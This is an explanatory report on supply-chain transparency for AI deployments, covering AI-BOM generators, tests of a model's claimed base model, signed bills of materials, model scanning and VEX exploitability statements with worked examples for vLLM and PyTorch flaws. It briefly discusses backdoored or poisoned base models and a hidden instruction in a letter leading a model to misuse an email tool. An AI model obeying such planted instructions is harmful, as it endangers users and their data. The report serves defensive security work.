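*ALOHA* (D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues, 2025) is a generator that downloads a model's metadata and model card text, looks for certain sections, and copies what it finds into CycloneDX fields. If the metadata names datasets, ALOHA fetches information on each and adds it as a separate component. In a test on 312 models, it could retrieve and structure the essential fields, but incomplete metadata and irregular model cards hindered it.

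A count of the headings in the 10,000 most downloaded models' cards found that few publishers follow Hugging Face's template. The template's most common heading, "Model Details", appeared 1,808 times. "Training Details" appeared 727 times, "Uses" 699 times and "Metrics" 482 times. Other publishers wrote "intended uses & limitations" (587) or "intended use" (343), which a program searching for the template's exact wording would miss.

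So hundreds of popular models had a section on intended use in early 2025, and most of them probably fall within the later sample. The count of zero in 97,940 therefore more likely means that the OWASP generator doesn't collect this information. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction logic may influence which fields appear. When a field in a generated AI-BOM is empty, a deployer should read the model's page, since the publisher may well have written something there.

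The opposite error also occurs. Although 99.99% of files had a description, only 211 (0.22%) had one that was more than a placeholder. Aetheris AI's *AI SBOM Generator API Documentation*, written for an earlier version of the same tool, describes how the tool first tries the model's metadata, card and configuration files, then infers values from context, and finally uses placeholders. Low-confidence values are not supposed to count towards the score. Yet the documentation's example, a file for the model DeepSeek-R1, gets credit for the limitation "Model may have limitations in certain domains", which could apply to any model.

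That earlier version scored 29 fields and had only one for external references, while the version in the study has four for them. A page with only a download link would have earned all 10 points for external references under the old list, and 5 under the new one if the tool also recorded the page's address, so scores from different versions aren't comparable. Scores may shift again, because OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025), which announced that OWASP was taking over the generator, lists better field checks and stronger completeness scoring among the project's aims.

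Comparisons within the study are more trustworthy because the same tool read every page. Among models whose pages named both a paper and a dataset, 49.04% of files recorded technical limitations, compared with 7.16% for models whose pages named neither. The share was 2.87% for the 18,667 models with no licence, dataset or paper. Publishers evidently differ a lot in how much they write, and the generator captures some of that difference. Across the whole sample, 39.35% of files named a dataset, 16.74% a technical limitation and 9.76% a safety risk. These figures probably underestimate what publishers disclosed, but it isn't clear by how much.

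### The score doesn't count the base model

None of this bears directly on whether the hospital could trace `medical-8b-q4` to `base-8b`. Erfan and colleagues don't include the base model among the fields whose availability they tabulate, and it isn't among the 29 fields in Aetheris AI's earlier list. Its absence from the study's table is odd, because the researchers say users need to know the base model and they collected that information from each model's Hugging Face metadata. They don't report how many models had it.

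If two uploaders published pages for the same quantised model that were identical except that only one named the base model, the two files would get the same score. A high score is therefore no evidence that a deployer can trace the model.

The top-ranked models make this worse. The 269 that reached the maximum of 68.7 are mostly large language models from well-known families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, including many redistributed or quantised copies and some medical models. These are derived models, much like the hospital's, so their parents matter. A hospital that runs the generator should check the resulting file for a `pedigree` entry. If there is none, it should look for a declared base model on the model's page and add it by hand.

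### Is the declared parent the real one?

Hugging Face lets a publisher name a base model in the model card's metadata. The publisher may leave it out, copy it from another page, or name the wrong version by mistake. A publisher may also have a reason to hide the base model, for instance if its licence forbids commercial use.

Attempts to map Hugging Face as a set of family trees depend on these declarations. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models this way. It found that licences tend to drift from restrictive to permissive from parent to child model, often in breach of the parent's terms, and that model cards become shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. The same people fill in the licence and the parent on the same page, and nobody checks either, so the licence finding is a reason to doubt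 the parent links too, although it doesn't give an error rate for them.

Links between models can also be missing. *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) describes most models as poorly documented. Its first map covers only the documented fraction, and the paper proposes filling in the rest from common patterns in how people train models. Inferred links are useful for finding candidates, but a deployer would want to test them before acting on them.

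One way to test a claimed parent is to compare what the two models produce. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, start from the observation that derived models keep answering much like their parents. Their test works roughly like this:

1. Send the same prompts to the suspected child and the suspected parent, and count how often both produce the same next token, the word or part of a word that comes next.
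2. Do the same for the suspected child and a set of control models that are unrelated to it.
3. Use a statistical test to decide whether agreement with the suspected parent is higher than agreement with the controls by more than chance would explain, correcting for the number of comparisons.

The test needs only the models' outputs. On two benchmarks with more than 600 models, ranging from 30 million to 4 billion parameters, 90–95% of the parent-child pairs it reported were correct (precision), and it found 80–90% of the real pairs (recall).

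The links that the test misses matter most to the hospital. If researchers find a backdoor in `base-8b` and the test finds no link to the hospital's model, there is still a fair chance that one exists. The invented model, with about 8 billion parameters, is also larger than any in the benchmarks.

A test's precision on a benchmark depends on the proportion of pairs that are related, which would usually be smaller when a large organisation screens its whole collection. Suppose a test wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models, and 10 of an organisation's 1,000 models descend from the flawed base. The test will flag about 10 unrelated models, so even if it catches all 10 descendants, about half of its alarms will be false. This matters less for the hospital, which has one model and one suspected parent.

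When both sets of weights are available, a deployer can compare them directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models started from separate random initialisations, the random numbers that fill a network before training begins. The test relies on the fact that a network's internal units can be reordered without changing what it computes. If two models began separately, unit 17 in one has no special relation to unit 17 in the other, so shuffling one model's units should leave the match about as good. A much better match in the original order is evidence of common ancestry. Comparing that match with those from many shuffled copies gives a p-value, the probability of a match at least this good if the models were independent.

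They tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair, and the method still worked after long fine-tuning. The exact p-values rely on assumptions about architecture and training. They offer a second test, which compares the models' internal activations, for cases where those assumptions fail or somebody has deliberately disguised a model. It was also reliable in their experiments, but it lacks the same mathematical guarantee. A sample of 21 models is small and gives little evidence of how often the method would fail across a repository of millions.

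For Deployment A, the hospital could download `base-8b` and compare weights, which seems the stronger test. For Deployment B, it could only compare outputs, and only if the provider's service exposes them without much filtering. Neither test works for every kind of descent. A weight comparison can miss a distilled model's teacher, since the two may share no weights. Two fine-tunes of the same base will also resemble each other, so a close match isn't enough to establish which model came first.

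### Signed lists

Statistical tests can catch a false or missing declaration afterwards, while signed lists aim to make the declaration harder to fake. A cryptographic signature ties a file's hash to the holder of a secret key, so anyone can check that this key holder signed this exact file. Someone who later alters the file can't produce a matching signature without the key.

*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues) proposes a "Trusted AI Bill of Materials" that links such signatures through every stage of building a system. It includes signed records for each training dataset, the set of datasets used together, and the training code and its SBOM. After training, the developer signs the weights and their configuration, which point back to the data and code. The record for the finished system points to the configuration and the code that runs the model. A deployer who receives the records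 can trace them back and check each hash.

A CVE in a library used only for training can be traced to the models trained with it, even though an ordinary SBOM of the finished assistant would not list that library.

The chain proves that certain key holders vouched for certain files and that the files haven't changed since, but not that the files were sound to begin with. *TAIBOM* lists detecting data poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in training data, as one of its uses, but its method is to compare hashes. This catches a dataset that someone altered after signing. If the harmful examples were already in the dataset when it was signed, the signatures will all be valid.

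Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that "trusted" doesn't imply complete security and depends on the honesty of dataset providers and the safety of the signing keys. They leave two practical problems to future work. The first is that there is no procedure yet for withdrawing the signatures that depend on a dataset later found to be poisoned. This is a serious gap in the `base-8b` scenario, because the signatures on the base model and its descendants would remain valid after the backdoor was discovered. The second is that signing petabytes of data is slow. They suggest signing a sample of blocks instead, which would save time, but the sample might well miss an attacker's changes to a few examples.

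The paper's evidence is a feature comparison across four invented use cases, none of which involves fine-tuning. It reports no measurements of a working deployment. The design treats weights as data, so a fine-tuner could presumably sign the base model's weights as an input, but as published it has no separate record for a parent model.

According to Erfan and colleagues, AIBoMGen, a tool by Vandendriessche and colleagues (2026), records the datasets, model metadata, computing environment and hashes while a model trains. It then produces a signed AI-BOM with attestations in the in-toto format, a common way of recording who did which step in building software. This is better evidence than a list the publisher writes from memory months later, but the record can't be created afterwards for models trained without such a tool.

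Other projects go further and use hardware. Laminator and AICert use processor features to certify facts about a model, and Atlas combines trusted execution environments (protected areas of a chip that can prove which code they ran) with public logs. With these tools, deployers rely less on the developer's word about which code and data went into a training run. But the records still cover only how the model was made. A model built from untampered data on certified hardware, with a perfect record, can be as easy to fool with a hidden instruction in a letter as any other model, and its record would not show this.

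### Scans of the model itself

A third kind of evidence comes from examining the model file and running the model, which takes work but doesn't require trusting the publisher. Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory turned to this approach after trying lists first, as they describe in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*. In their first pilot, they designed a detailed AI-BOM with ten categories of information. Many entries depended on publishers' statements that nobody could verify, and filling in the form by hand took too much effort to keep up at scale.

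In a second pilot, they used the list on the laboratory's internal AI platform and completed it for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions required information that Meta hadn't released. They concluded that developers and deployers need separate questions, because a deployer can answer for its servers and updates but not for the training data. More importantly, they found that the list could identify a model's components but not how they combine to create a weakness.

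Their AI Risk Scanning framework, AIRS, has 41 fields, many of which hold the output of a test. To demonstrate it, they scanned a 4-bit quantised version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model. In the file checks, the loader accepted a weights file in safetensors, a format that can't run code, when its hash matched. It blocked a file in the unsafe pickle format and rejected a weights file in which they had changed a single byte.

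The behavioural probe was much weaker. It looked for contaminated or poisoned data by measuring how much probability the model gave to certain passages, since models tend to give higher probability to text they saw in training. On 30 items, its AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect separation) was 0.512 for the control and 0.646 for the contaminated case. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, the probe flagged half of the contaminated items. It also flagged 26.7% in the control, where a probe with no signal should flag about 5%, which suggests that 30 items are too few to settle much. Nathanson and colleagues call their probes informative but not definitive. They recommend them for deciding what to look at next and for spotting changes between versions, but advise against using them to accept or reject a model.

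AIRS lists the base model only as a field the record "should" contain, and its value is whatever the publisher declared. AIRS acknowledges that lineage may rest on publishers' claims and prefers hashes and signatures where these exist. A scan of this kind would therefore work well alongside the weight comparison described above, which AIRS doesn't include.

For now, the framework also covers only the model, not connectors, document stores, tools or prompt injection through them. A scan could confirm that the hospital's quantised file is the one it downloaded and that loading it won't run hidden code. It wouldn't show whether a hidden instruction in a letter could make the model misuse the email tool.

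## What does an exploitability statement say?

An accurate component list can leave a deployer with more warnings than it can investigate. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Bound Advisory Automation for Agentic AI*, cite an earlier estimate, which they didn't test, that about 95% of the vulnerabilities in listed components are not exploitable in the product that contains them. If that is roughly right, a hospital whose scanner reports 200 vulnerabilities has about ten that are exploitable. A VEX statement records someone's judgement about whether a particular vulnerability is exploitable in a particular product.

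### Where VEX came from

VEX grew out of US work on SBOMs. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, ran a public process on software transparency, and a working group that came out of it began work on VEX in 2020. NTIA's *Vulnerability-Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2021), a one-page overview dated 27 September, already has the four statuses used today. CISA later took over coordination and published the group's longer documents in 2022 and 2023.

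Radanliev and colleagues present VEX as a response to Log4j, but NTIA's overview came out more than two months before that flaw became public. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a US government meeting in July 2025 said VEX began with a large software supplier that wanted to spend less on customer support. That is plausible, since publishing "not affected" saves the supplier from answering the same question hundreds of times. It also gives the supplier a reason to publish "not affected" too readily, so the explanation attached to the claim matters.

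### The parts of a statement

CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) distinguishes a statement from the document that holds it. Each statement gives exactly one status for exactly one vulnerability in one or more products. The document names the author, who must be a person or an organisation, and includes an identifier, a version number and the dates of first issue and last update. If a tool drafted the text, the document names it in a separate field, and the author remains responsible for the content.

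Suppose someone discloses a flaw in the image decoder of `example-engine` 0.9.2, the invented inference engine in Deployment A. The hospital's assistant handles only text and never calls the decoder. In OpenVEX, one of the four main ways to write VEX, the core of the hospital's statement might look like this, with the file's own identifier and header left out and an invented CVE number:

```json
{
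  "author": "security@hospital.example",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-01T09:00:00Z",
  "version": 1,
  "statements": [
    {
      "vulnerability": { "name": "CVE-2026-00000" },
      "products": [
        {
          "@id": "pkg:generic/document-assistant@2.1",
          "subcomponents": [
            { "@id": "pkg:pypi/example-engine@0.9.2" }
          ]
        }
      ],
      "status": "not_affected",
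      "justification": "vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path",
      "impact_statement": "The assistant never calls the image decoder."
    }
  ]
}
```

The product is the assistant, and the subcomponent is the engine, which contains the flaw. CISA describes this as a common use of VEX, where the component is affected but the product containing it is not. The ML-BOM shown earlier names the assistant but has no PURL or version for it, so the hospital would have to add them before a program could reliably match the two files.

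The vulnerability identifier should be a well-known one, such as a CVE, but CISA also lets the statement's author invent one. An invented identifier is useful only to people who have agreed on it, because other people's scanners won't look for it.

VEX has no default status, so a deployer learns nothing about a vulnerability if the supplier hasn't published a statement on it. CISA's *When to Issue VEX Information* (2023) warns users not to treat a missing statement as a sign that there is no risk.

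### The four statuses

- **Not affected** (`not_affected`): the vulnerability doesn't affect the product, and the user needn't do anything. The author has to give a reason.
- **Affected** (`affected`): the vulnerability affects the product, and the author recommends some action.
- **Fixed** (`fixed`): the listed versions of the product contain a fix.
- **Under investigation** (`under_investigation`): the author doesn't know yet and expects to issue an update.

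A "fixed" statement is useful when a component's version number doesn't show that it has been repaired. Suppliers sometimes patch a component themselves before its maintainers publish a new release. A scanner then detects the old version number and keeps raising the alarm unless a "fixed" statement suppresses it.

An "affected" statement must come with an action statement. CISA's *VEX Use Cases* (2022) requires the action statement to tell the product's user what to do. The 2023 requirements are slightly weaker, because the action statement is mandatory but only "should" describe a way to remove or reduce the problem. In SPDX's example, *VexAffectedVulnAssessmentRelationship*, the action is to upgrade to version 1.4 of the application. Friedman's slides for *Your Software is not Vulnerable* (2021) also list learning more about the vulnerability and adding other layers of defence. An author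 can therefore mark a product as affected when no repaired version exists, as is usual with model flaws.

The deployer also can't judge from the status how urgent the problem is. CISA notes that "affected" does not describe how far attackers are already using the flaw, although the author can add that information to the action statement.

### Five reasons for "not affected"

The 2022 rules required a written explanation, called an impact statement, with every "not affected". Since 2023 the author can give either an impact statement or one of five standard justifications, and may give both. The justifications are machine-readable, so a deployer can set a policy on them, for example to accept some automatically and send others to a person. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) defines them and gives examples:

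| Justification | What the author claims | One of CISA's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Component not present | The product doesn't contain the component | A product in Python and Elixir, with no Java code, can't have the Log4j flaw |
| Vulnerable code not present | The component is there, but the defective code isn't | The compiler removed the function |
| Vulnerable code not in execute path | The code is there, but the product never runs it | An application used OpenSSL only for random numbers, so Heartbleed didn't matter |
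| Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary | The code may run, but an attacker can't influence it | A logging function runs only during installation or after a hardware fault |
| Inline mitigations already exist | An attacker can reach the code, but built-in protection stops the attack | A device's own firewall blocks the ports that EternalBlue uses |

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and EternalBlue is an attack on Windows file sharing.

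The last two justifications are easy to confuse, and CISA uses EternalBlue to show the difference. If the device has the file-sharing ports switched off and the user can't switch them on, the adversary can't control the vulnerable code. If the ports are open but a built-in firewall that the user can't change blocks access to them, the product has an inline mitigation. CISA's definition of an inline mitigation requires that the user can't change the protection and that it completely prevents known attacks.

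This creates a difficulty for software with many optional features, such as most AI frameworks. Suppose the engine's maintainers ship the image decoder switched off, and any user can switch it on. The maintainers can't claim an inline mitigation, because the user can remove it. They can't really claim that the code is outside the execute path, since CISA reserves that justification for code that can never run in the context of the application. Their accurate statement is "affected", with an action such as leaving the decoder off. A hospital that has left it off can then write a "not affected" statement for its own installation.

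Some of these claims are also much easier to check than others. A deployer can confirm that a component is absent by looking for it. OpenVEX warns that the adversary-control and inline-mitigation justifications may be hard to prove conclusively, and notes that attackers have often bypassed mitigations with small changes to existing exploits. CISA also excludes chained attacks, in which an attacker uses one vulnerability to reach another. A "not affected" statement can therefore be correct when written and become wrong after someone finds a second flaw.

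Even official examples sometimes use the wrong label. The example in SPDX's *VexNotAffectedVulnAssessmentRelationship* uses "component not present" but explains that the product isn't using "this vulnerable part of this library", so the library is evidently there. A sample statement in the OpenVEX specification, repeated in Chainguard's *What is OpenVEX*, uses the same label for a product whose developers removed the vulnerable code with a patch. By CISA's definitions, that justification should have been "vulnerable code not present". Neither mistake would put anyone in danger, but a deployer that automatically accepts "component not present" because it is easy to check would be accepting a different claim.

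CISA has archived the *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) Status Justification Document (June 2022)*, with a notice that archived material may be out of date. The document's list of justifications is still in use, and three of the four main encodings adopt it unchanged.

### Four ways to write it down

CISA's requirements don't prescribe a file format. The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), from the standards body OASIS, is a format for complete security advisories and includes a profile for VEX. OASIS (2022) approved version 2.0 that November, and it later became the international standard ISO/IEC 20153. Version 2.1 was still a draft in February 2026. OpenVEX is a much smaller format. The community project behind it argues in its overview that VEX should stay separate from any particular SBOM format. CycloneDX can hold VEX information in the BOM itself or in a separate file.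 SPDX 3 represents it in its security profile, using the same kind of relationship records that link a model to its ancestor.

| | CSAF | OpenVEX | CycloneDX | SPDX 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not affected | `known_not_affected` | `not_affected` | `not_affected` or `false_positive` | `doesNotAffect` relationship |
| Affected | `known_affected`, with optional first and last affected versions | `affected` | `exploitable` | `affects` relationship |
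| Fixed | `fixed`, with optional first fixed version | `fixed` | `resolved` or `resolved_with_pedigree` | `fixedIn` relationship |
| Under investigation | `under_investigation` | `under_investigation` | `in_triage` | `underInvestigationFor` relationship |
| Reasons for "not affected" | CISA's five | CISA's five | Nine of its own, such as `requires_configuration` | CISA's five |
| What to do | Remediation categories plus text | Free text | Response codes plus text | Free text |
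| No fix is coming | `no_fix_planned` | Free text only | `will_not_fix` or `can_not_fix` | Free text only |

The four statuses survive conversion fairly well, but reasons and remedies often don't. CycloneDX's `requires_configuration` means that an attacker can exploit the flaw only if a certain option is set, which suits the image decoder well. CISA's list has no equivalent, so a converter has to choose the nearest label, perhaps "vulnerable code not in execute path", and the recipient no longer learns that changing one setting would expose the product. CycloneDX also has `protected_by_mitigating_control`, for measures that reduce the likelihood or impact of an attack. If a converter turns this into CISA's inline mitigation, it presents partial protection as complete.

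Translating CISA's list into CycloneDX is also awkward. CycloneDX has no value that simply means the component is absent, although Anchore's *Annotations and VEX*, the documentation for a commercial security scanner, describes the five justifications as having direct equivalents there. The candidates are `code_not_present`, which is about code, and `requires_dependency`, which means that an attack needs a dependency the product lacks. OpenVEX is more cautious, calling the need to translate CycloneDX's labels "not ideal".

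Anchore's software shows how a converter can lose information that both formats could have held. Users can mark a vulnerability "fix not planned", which the software lists as a justification. CycloneDX has no matching justification, so the software leaves the value out of CycloneDX exports. However, CycloneDX does have an equivalent value, `will_not_fix`, in its separate response field.

CSAF distinguishes between remedies more finely than OpenVEX or SPDX. In OASIS's *Common Security Advisory Framework Version 2.1* (2025), a workaround avoids exposure to the flaw, while a mitigation lowers the risk without resolving it. The draft also separates "none available" from "no fix planned", which often applies to products that their makers have abandoned. OpenVEX and SPDX put all of this in a sentence in the action statement. A person could still read those sentences, but a hospital could not use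 a program to list the products that will never get a fix.

CSAF 2.1 also adds an "unknown" status for products that nobody is investigating. The nearest standard status is "under investigation", which would lead readers to expect an answer that may never come.

A statement's author and date can be lost in a similar way. A statement without its own author or date takes them from the document around it, as SPDX's *VexVulnAssessmentRelationship* specifies. A program that copies only the statement would lose both, leaving readers no basis for deciding whether to believe it. CISA requires anyone who detaches a statement to put it in a new document and copy the relevant details across.

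A file can also be valid in its format without meeting the requirements for VEX. The SPDX schema makes both the justification and the impact statement optional, so ordinary validation will accept a "not affected" status with no reason given, even though SPDX requires authors to supply one of the two.

### How a scanner combines the files

A scanner automates the matching done by hand in the Log4j example. It turns each match between the SBOM and a vulnerability database into a finding, then keeps or hides that finding according to any VEX statement about the same vulnerability in the same product.

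That match can fail on either the vulnerability or the product. One vulnerability often has several names. OpenVEX gives the example of an old Log4j flaw, CVE-2019-17571, which has six other identifiers from GitHub, Linux distributors and security firms. If the database returns GitHub's identifier and the supplier's statement uses only the CVE, the scanner needs a list of aliases to match them. Products can instead be matched too broadly. bomdrift, a small open-source tool, lets a statement with no version number match every version of a package. A "not affected" statement written that way for this year's release would also hide the flaw in next year's, even if the developers had since added the vulnerable code.

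If a scanner misses a valid exploitability statement, the hospital wastes an hour on a false alarm. Applying a statement too widely is the worse error, because the scanner then hides a warning the hospital needs to see.

DefectDojo, an open-source system that collects findings from many scanners, sets each finding as active or inactive according to its exploitability status. Findings marked "not affected" or "fixed" become inactive, while "affected" findings stay active. "Under investigation" findings also stay active, but unverified and at the lowest severity. DefectDojo keeps a finding active if it doesn't recognise the status, so that real vulnerabilities aren't missed because of an unfamiliar status. This precaution is already useful because the AI-BOM system described in *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) produces two nonstandard statuses, "Affected: Mitigated" and "Affected: Requires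 Review".

By contrast, Anchore's *Vulnerability Annotations and VEX* explains that a vulnerability marked "not affected" or "fixed" disappears from the total count and the default list. Users can change the filters to bring it back. A manager who sees the total fall can't tell from the number alone whether staff patched the software or wrote statements.

None of this helps with `base-8b` if the scanner doesn't read pedigrees, because there is then no finding for a VEX statement to answer.

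### Who can write one, and whom to believe

CISA lists many possible authors, including suppliers, open-source maintainers, security researchers, coordinating bodies, makers of scanning tools, regulators, auditors and "sophisticated software users". Normally only the supplier knows the product's internals, and only the deployer knows how it has set the product up, so their statements work best together. The supplier of an assistant can explain which settings expose a flaw, and the hospital can record which settings it uses. The hospital's statement should name its own installation as the product and stay in the hospital's own systems, because it may not hold for another hospital that has the decoder switched on.

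A statement about a component doesn't automatically apply to the product built on it. CISA advises each supplier along the chain to make its own assessment, with a narrow exception. If the engine's maintainers mark it "not affected" because it doesn't contain the vulnerable component or code, a supplier further along can usually inherit that status, unless someone has put the code back. The other three justifications depend on how a product uses the component, so a supplier can't safely inherit them without checking.

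Statements that seem to disagree may be about different products. If the engine's maintainers write "affected" for the engine and the hospital writes "not affected" for the assistant, both can be right. A real conflict arises when, for example, the assistant's vendor writes "not affected" and a researcher writes "affected" for the same version. VEX does not settle such conflicts. CSAF forbids an author from giving one product contradictory statuses for the same vulnerability in the same document, but this rule doesn't cover separate documents by different authors. In OpenVEX, later statements override earlier ones. That works well for one author whose knowledge improves over time, but if a tool applies it across authors, a careless vendor could override a researcher's finding by reissuing its own statement.

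CISA lets the person using a statement decide whom to trust. It says that treating a supplier as the authority on its own products is common and reasonable, but doesn't require it. It recommends signing statements, but, as with signed AI-BOMs, a valid signature doesn't show that the author did the analysis. A workable policy for a hospital would be to rank the authors it trusts, take the latest statement from each, and send the case to a person whenever a credible author writes "affected". This gives the vendor's statement less than full weight, which seems right because the vendor benefits from reporting few problems.

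### How much VEX is there, and do tools agree?

Adoption of VEX appears to be low. Participants at the July 2025 government meeting said it had remained low and that companies weren't producing VEX statements unless an organisation told them to. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* records the impressions of people at one meeting, so it is weaker evidence than a count of suppliers would be. The participants' account does fit the incentives, since no general law requires suppliers to publish VEX statements. CISA acknowledges that many open-source projects lack the resources to write and update statements, and most AI frameworks are open source.

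Some large suppliers do publish it routinely. Red Hat, which sells Linux and related software, issues VEX files in CSAF format and changed some of their details in 2026, including how it writes titles. Even an experienced publisher's files can be confusing. In a public bug report, a user of Red Hat's data asked whether one file, about a 2025 vulnerability, intentionally gives a workaround for products it also lists as not affected. The CSAF 2.1 draft would prohibit this combination, so a validator could catch it.

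The best evidence on tools concerns the statements they generate. *Vexed by VEX Tools* (2025), from researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, ran seven scanners (Trivy, Grype, DepScan, Scout, Snyk, OSV and Vexy) on three sets of container images, which package programs with the software they need. The researchers compared the results using the Jaccard index, which is the number of findings two tools share divided by the number that at least one of them reports, and a related measure, the Tversky index. If one tool reports 80 vulnerabilities, another reports 120, and 60 appear in both lists, the Jaccard index is 60/140, or about 0.43.

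Agreement was low, and the difference in vulnerability databases had the largest effect of the factors tested. So a hospital that changes scanners may see its list of problems change even though its software hasn't. The study doesn't test whether different tools read the same supplier's VEX file in the same way. The differences described above in how tools treat missing versions and unfamiliar statuses suggest that they sometimes won't.

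Low adoption has encouraged attempts to write the statements automatically. Go's official vulnerability checker, govulncheck, can produce VEX statements for Go programs, marking each "affected" or "not affected". *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, describes a proposal by Ashiwal and colleagues to use language models to turn scattered, human-readable vulnerability reports into VEX documents.

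Radanliev and colleagues' framework for AI systems combines an SBOM, an AI-BOM and records of what the software did while running, then generates a signed CSAF advisory. They tested it on about 10,000 component entries in synthetic workloads of 50 to 5,000 components. Precision was 0.96 and recall was 0.92, and false positives fell by up to 42% compared with matching an SBOM against CVEs. Adding the AI-BOM changed the exploitability result in 31% of the cases involving AI-specific parts.

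Radanliev and colleagues present these results as evidence that the approach is feasible, and don't claim that they predict accuracy in real deployments. If the recall figure did carry over, the system would miss about eight in every hundred exploitable vulnerabilities, and a deployer that used its output to suppress alerts wouldn't know which ones. Runtime evidence is also limited because code that didn't run during the test might run later, when a user does something new.

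*VEX-Bench* (September 2026) tests whether language-model agents can do the assessment. Each agent receives a snapshot of a project's source code and a publicly disclosed CVE in a dependency. It must classify the vulnerability's exploitability and justify its answer with evidence from the code and the advisory, but it doesn't have to build a working attack. The agents have no access to deployed systems. This is a reasonable test of the work a supplier does before issuing a statement, but it can't measure how well an agent would judge a particular hospital's installation, where the answer may depend on a setting that isn't in the source code.

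## How well does this work for flaws in AI frameworks?

AI-BOMs and VEX statements should suit framework flaws, because a disclosure normally names a package, the affected releases and a fixed version. The method works for two flaws disclosed in April 2025, as long as someone reads the conditions in the advisory. It works much less well when one project has copied another's code, when a public record gives the wrong version, or when the danger is in a model file.

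Suppose that in May 2025 the hospital's self-hosted assistant, Deployment A, runs on vLLM 0.7.3 instead of the invented `example-engine`. vLLM is a popular open-source inference engine that relies on PyTorch, the library that does the model's arithmetic. The hospital has PyTorch 2.5.1, and the AI-BOM lists the two as `pkg:pypi/vllm@0.7.3` and `pkg:pypi/torch@2.5.1`.

### The Mooncake flaw in vLLM

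On 29 April 2025 vLLM's maintainers disclosed CVE-2025-32444, a flaw in vLLM's code for connecting to Mooncake. When a large model runs across several servers, they have to exchange the KV cache, which holds the model's intermediate results for the text it has read so far. Mooncake is an optional system for moving that cache. vLLM's connecting code listened on all of the server's network interfaces and unpacked incoming messages with pickle, a Python format that can run code when unpacked. An attacker who could reach the server over the network could therefore run code on it.

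OSV's *GHSA-hj4w-hm2g-p6w5* (2025), a copy of the maintainers' advisory, lists the severity as 10.0, the maximum. The flaw affects versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 and is fixed in 0.8.5. The advisory opens with a note that installations without the Mooncake integration are not vulnerable. NVD's *CVE-2025-32444*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the same versions, condition and fix, but it isn't independent confirmation because NVD took its description from GitHub, where the maintainers published theirs.

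A scanner that compares 0.7.3 with the range will raise an alert at the highest severity. It can't rule the alert out, because the range is in structured fields and the condition about Mooncake is in a sentence. The hospital uses one server and has never turned the integration on, so it can write this OpenVEX statement:

```json
{
  "vulnerability": {
    "name": "CVE-2025-32444",
    "aliases": ["GHSA-hj4w-hm2g-p6w5"]
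  },
  "products": [
    {
      "@id": "pkg:generic/document-assistant@2.1",
      "subcomponents": [{ "@id": "pkg:pypi/vllm@0.7.3" }]
    }
  ],
  "status": "not_affected",
  "justification": "vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path",
  "impact_statement": "Single server; Mooncake integration not in use. Review if this changes."
}
```

The accurate justification is that the hospital's installation never runs the flawed file, `mooncake_pipe.py`. "Component not present" would be wrong even though the hospital never installed Mooncake, because the file is part of vLLM's own source code and comes with every copy of vLLM in the affected range. CycloneDX's `requires_configuration` would fit even better.

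The statement covers only one CVE. GitLab's advisory database lists an earlier flaw in the same integration, CVE-2025-29783, introduced in 0.6.5 and fixed in 0.8.0. A Mooncake user who upgraded to 0.8.0 because of that flaw still had the later one. The hospital can write two statements with the same reason, or upgrade to 0.8.5 and need neither. With a single server, upgrading is probably less work.

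A third flaw, CVE-2025-47277, shows how a supplier has to answer the same question. It affects PyNcclPipe, another way of moving the KV cache, in the same releases. Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025) lists four conditions that must all hold:

1. The installation uses V0, vLLM's older engine.
2. It uses PyNcclPipe, in vLLM 0.6.5 to 0.8.4.
3. The server is on some network besides the isolated one meant for traffic between vLLM servers.
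4. The operator relies on an option called `--kv-ip` to keep untrusted networks out.

Red Hat's three products that include vLLM don't meet these conditions by default. Red Hat still declares them affected because customers can change the settings. As with the image decoder, each customer has to assess its own installation. The hospital meets the first condition because V0 was the default before 0.8.0. It doesn't use PyNcclPipe, so it can mark its installation "not affected".

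### The PyTorch loading flaw

CVE-2025-32434 is a flaw in `torch.load`, PyTorch's function for opening saved model files. Many of these files use pickle, so opening one can run hidden code. Setting `weights_only=True` is meant to prevent this, and PyTorch's documentation presented it as the safe choice. Ji'an Zhou found that a file could run code even with the setting on (report reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*). According to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), the flaw affects PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, was fixed in 2.6.0, and has a severity score of 9.3.

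The claim the hospital can make depends on the format of its weights. If the uploader supplied them as safetensors, which can't carry code, the engine doesn't need to open them with `torch.load`. "Vulnerable code not in execute path" may then be true, but the hospital has to check the rest of the assistant before making that claim. Retrieval software often has its own small model for searching documents, which may have come as a pickle file.

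If the weights themselves are in a pickle file, the assistant opens a stranger's file with the defective function. None of the five justifications applies. The hospital can't claim that an adversary has no control over the input, since it doesn't know who made the file. The statement has to be:

```json
{
  "vulnerability": { "name": "CVE-2025-32434" },
  "products": [
    {
      "@id": "pkg:generic/document-assistant@2.1",
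      "subcomponents": [{ "@id": "pkg:pypi/torch@2.5.1" }]
    }
  ],
  "status": "affected",
  "action_statement": "Upgrade PyTorch to 2.6.0 or later. Until then, load only safetensors files."
}
```

After the upgrade the version number no longer matches, and the hospital needs no statement at all.

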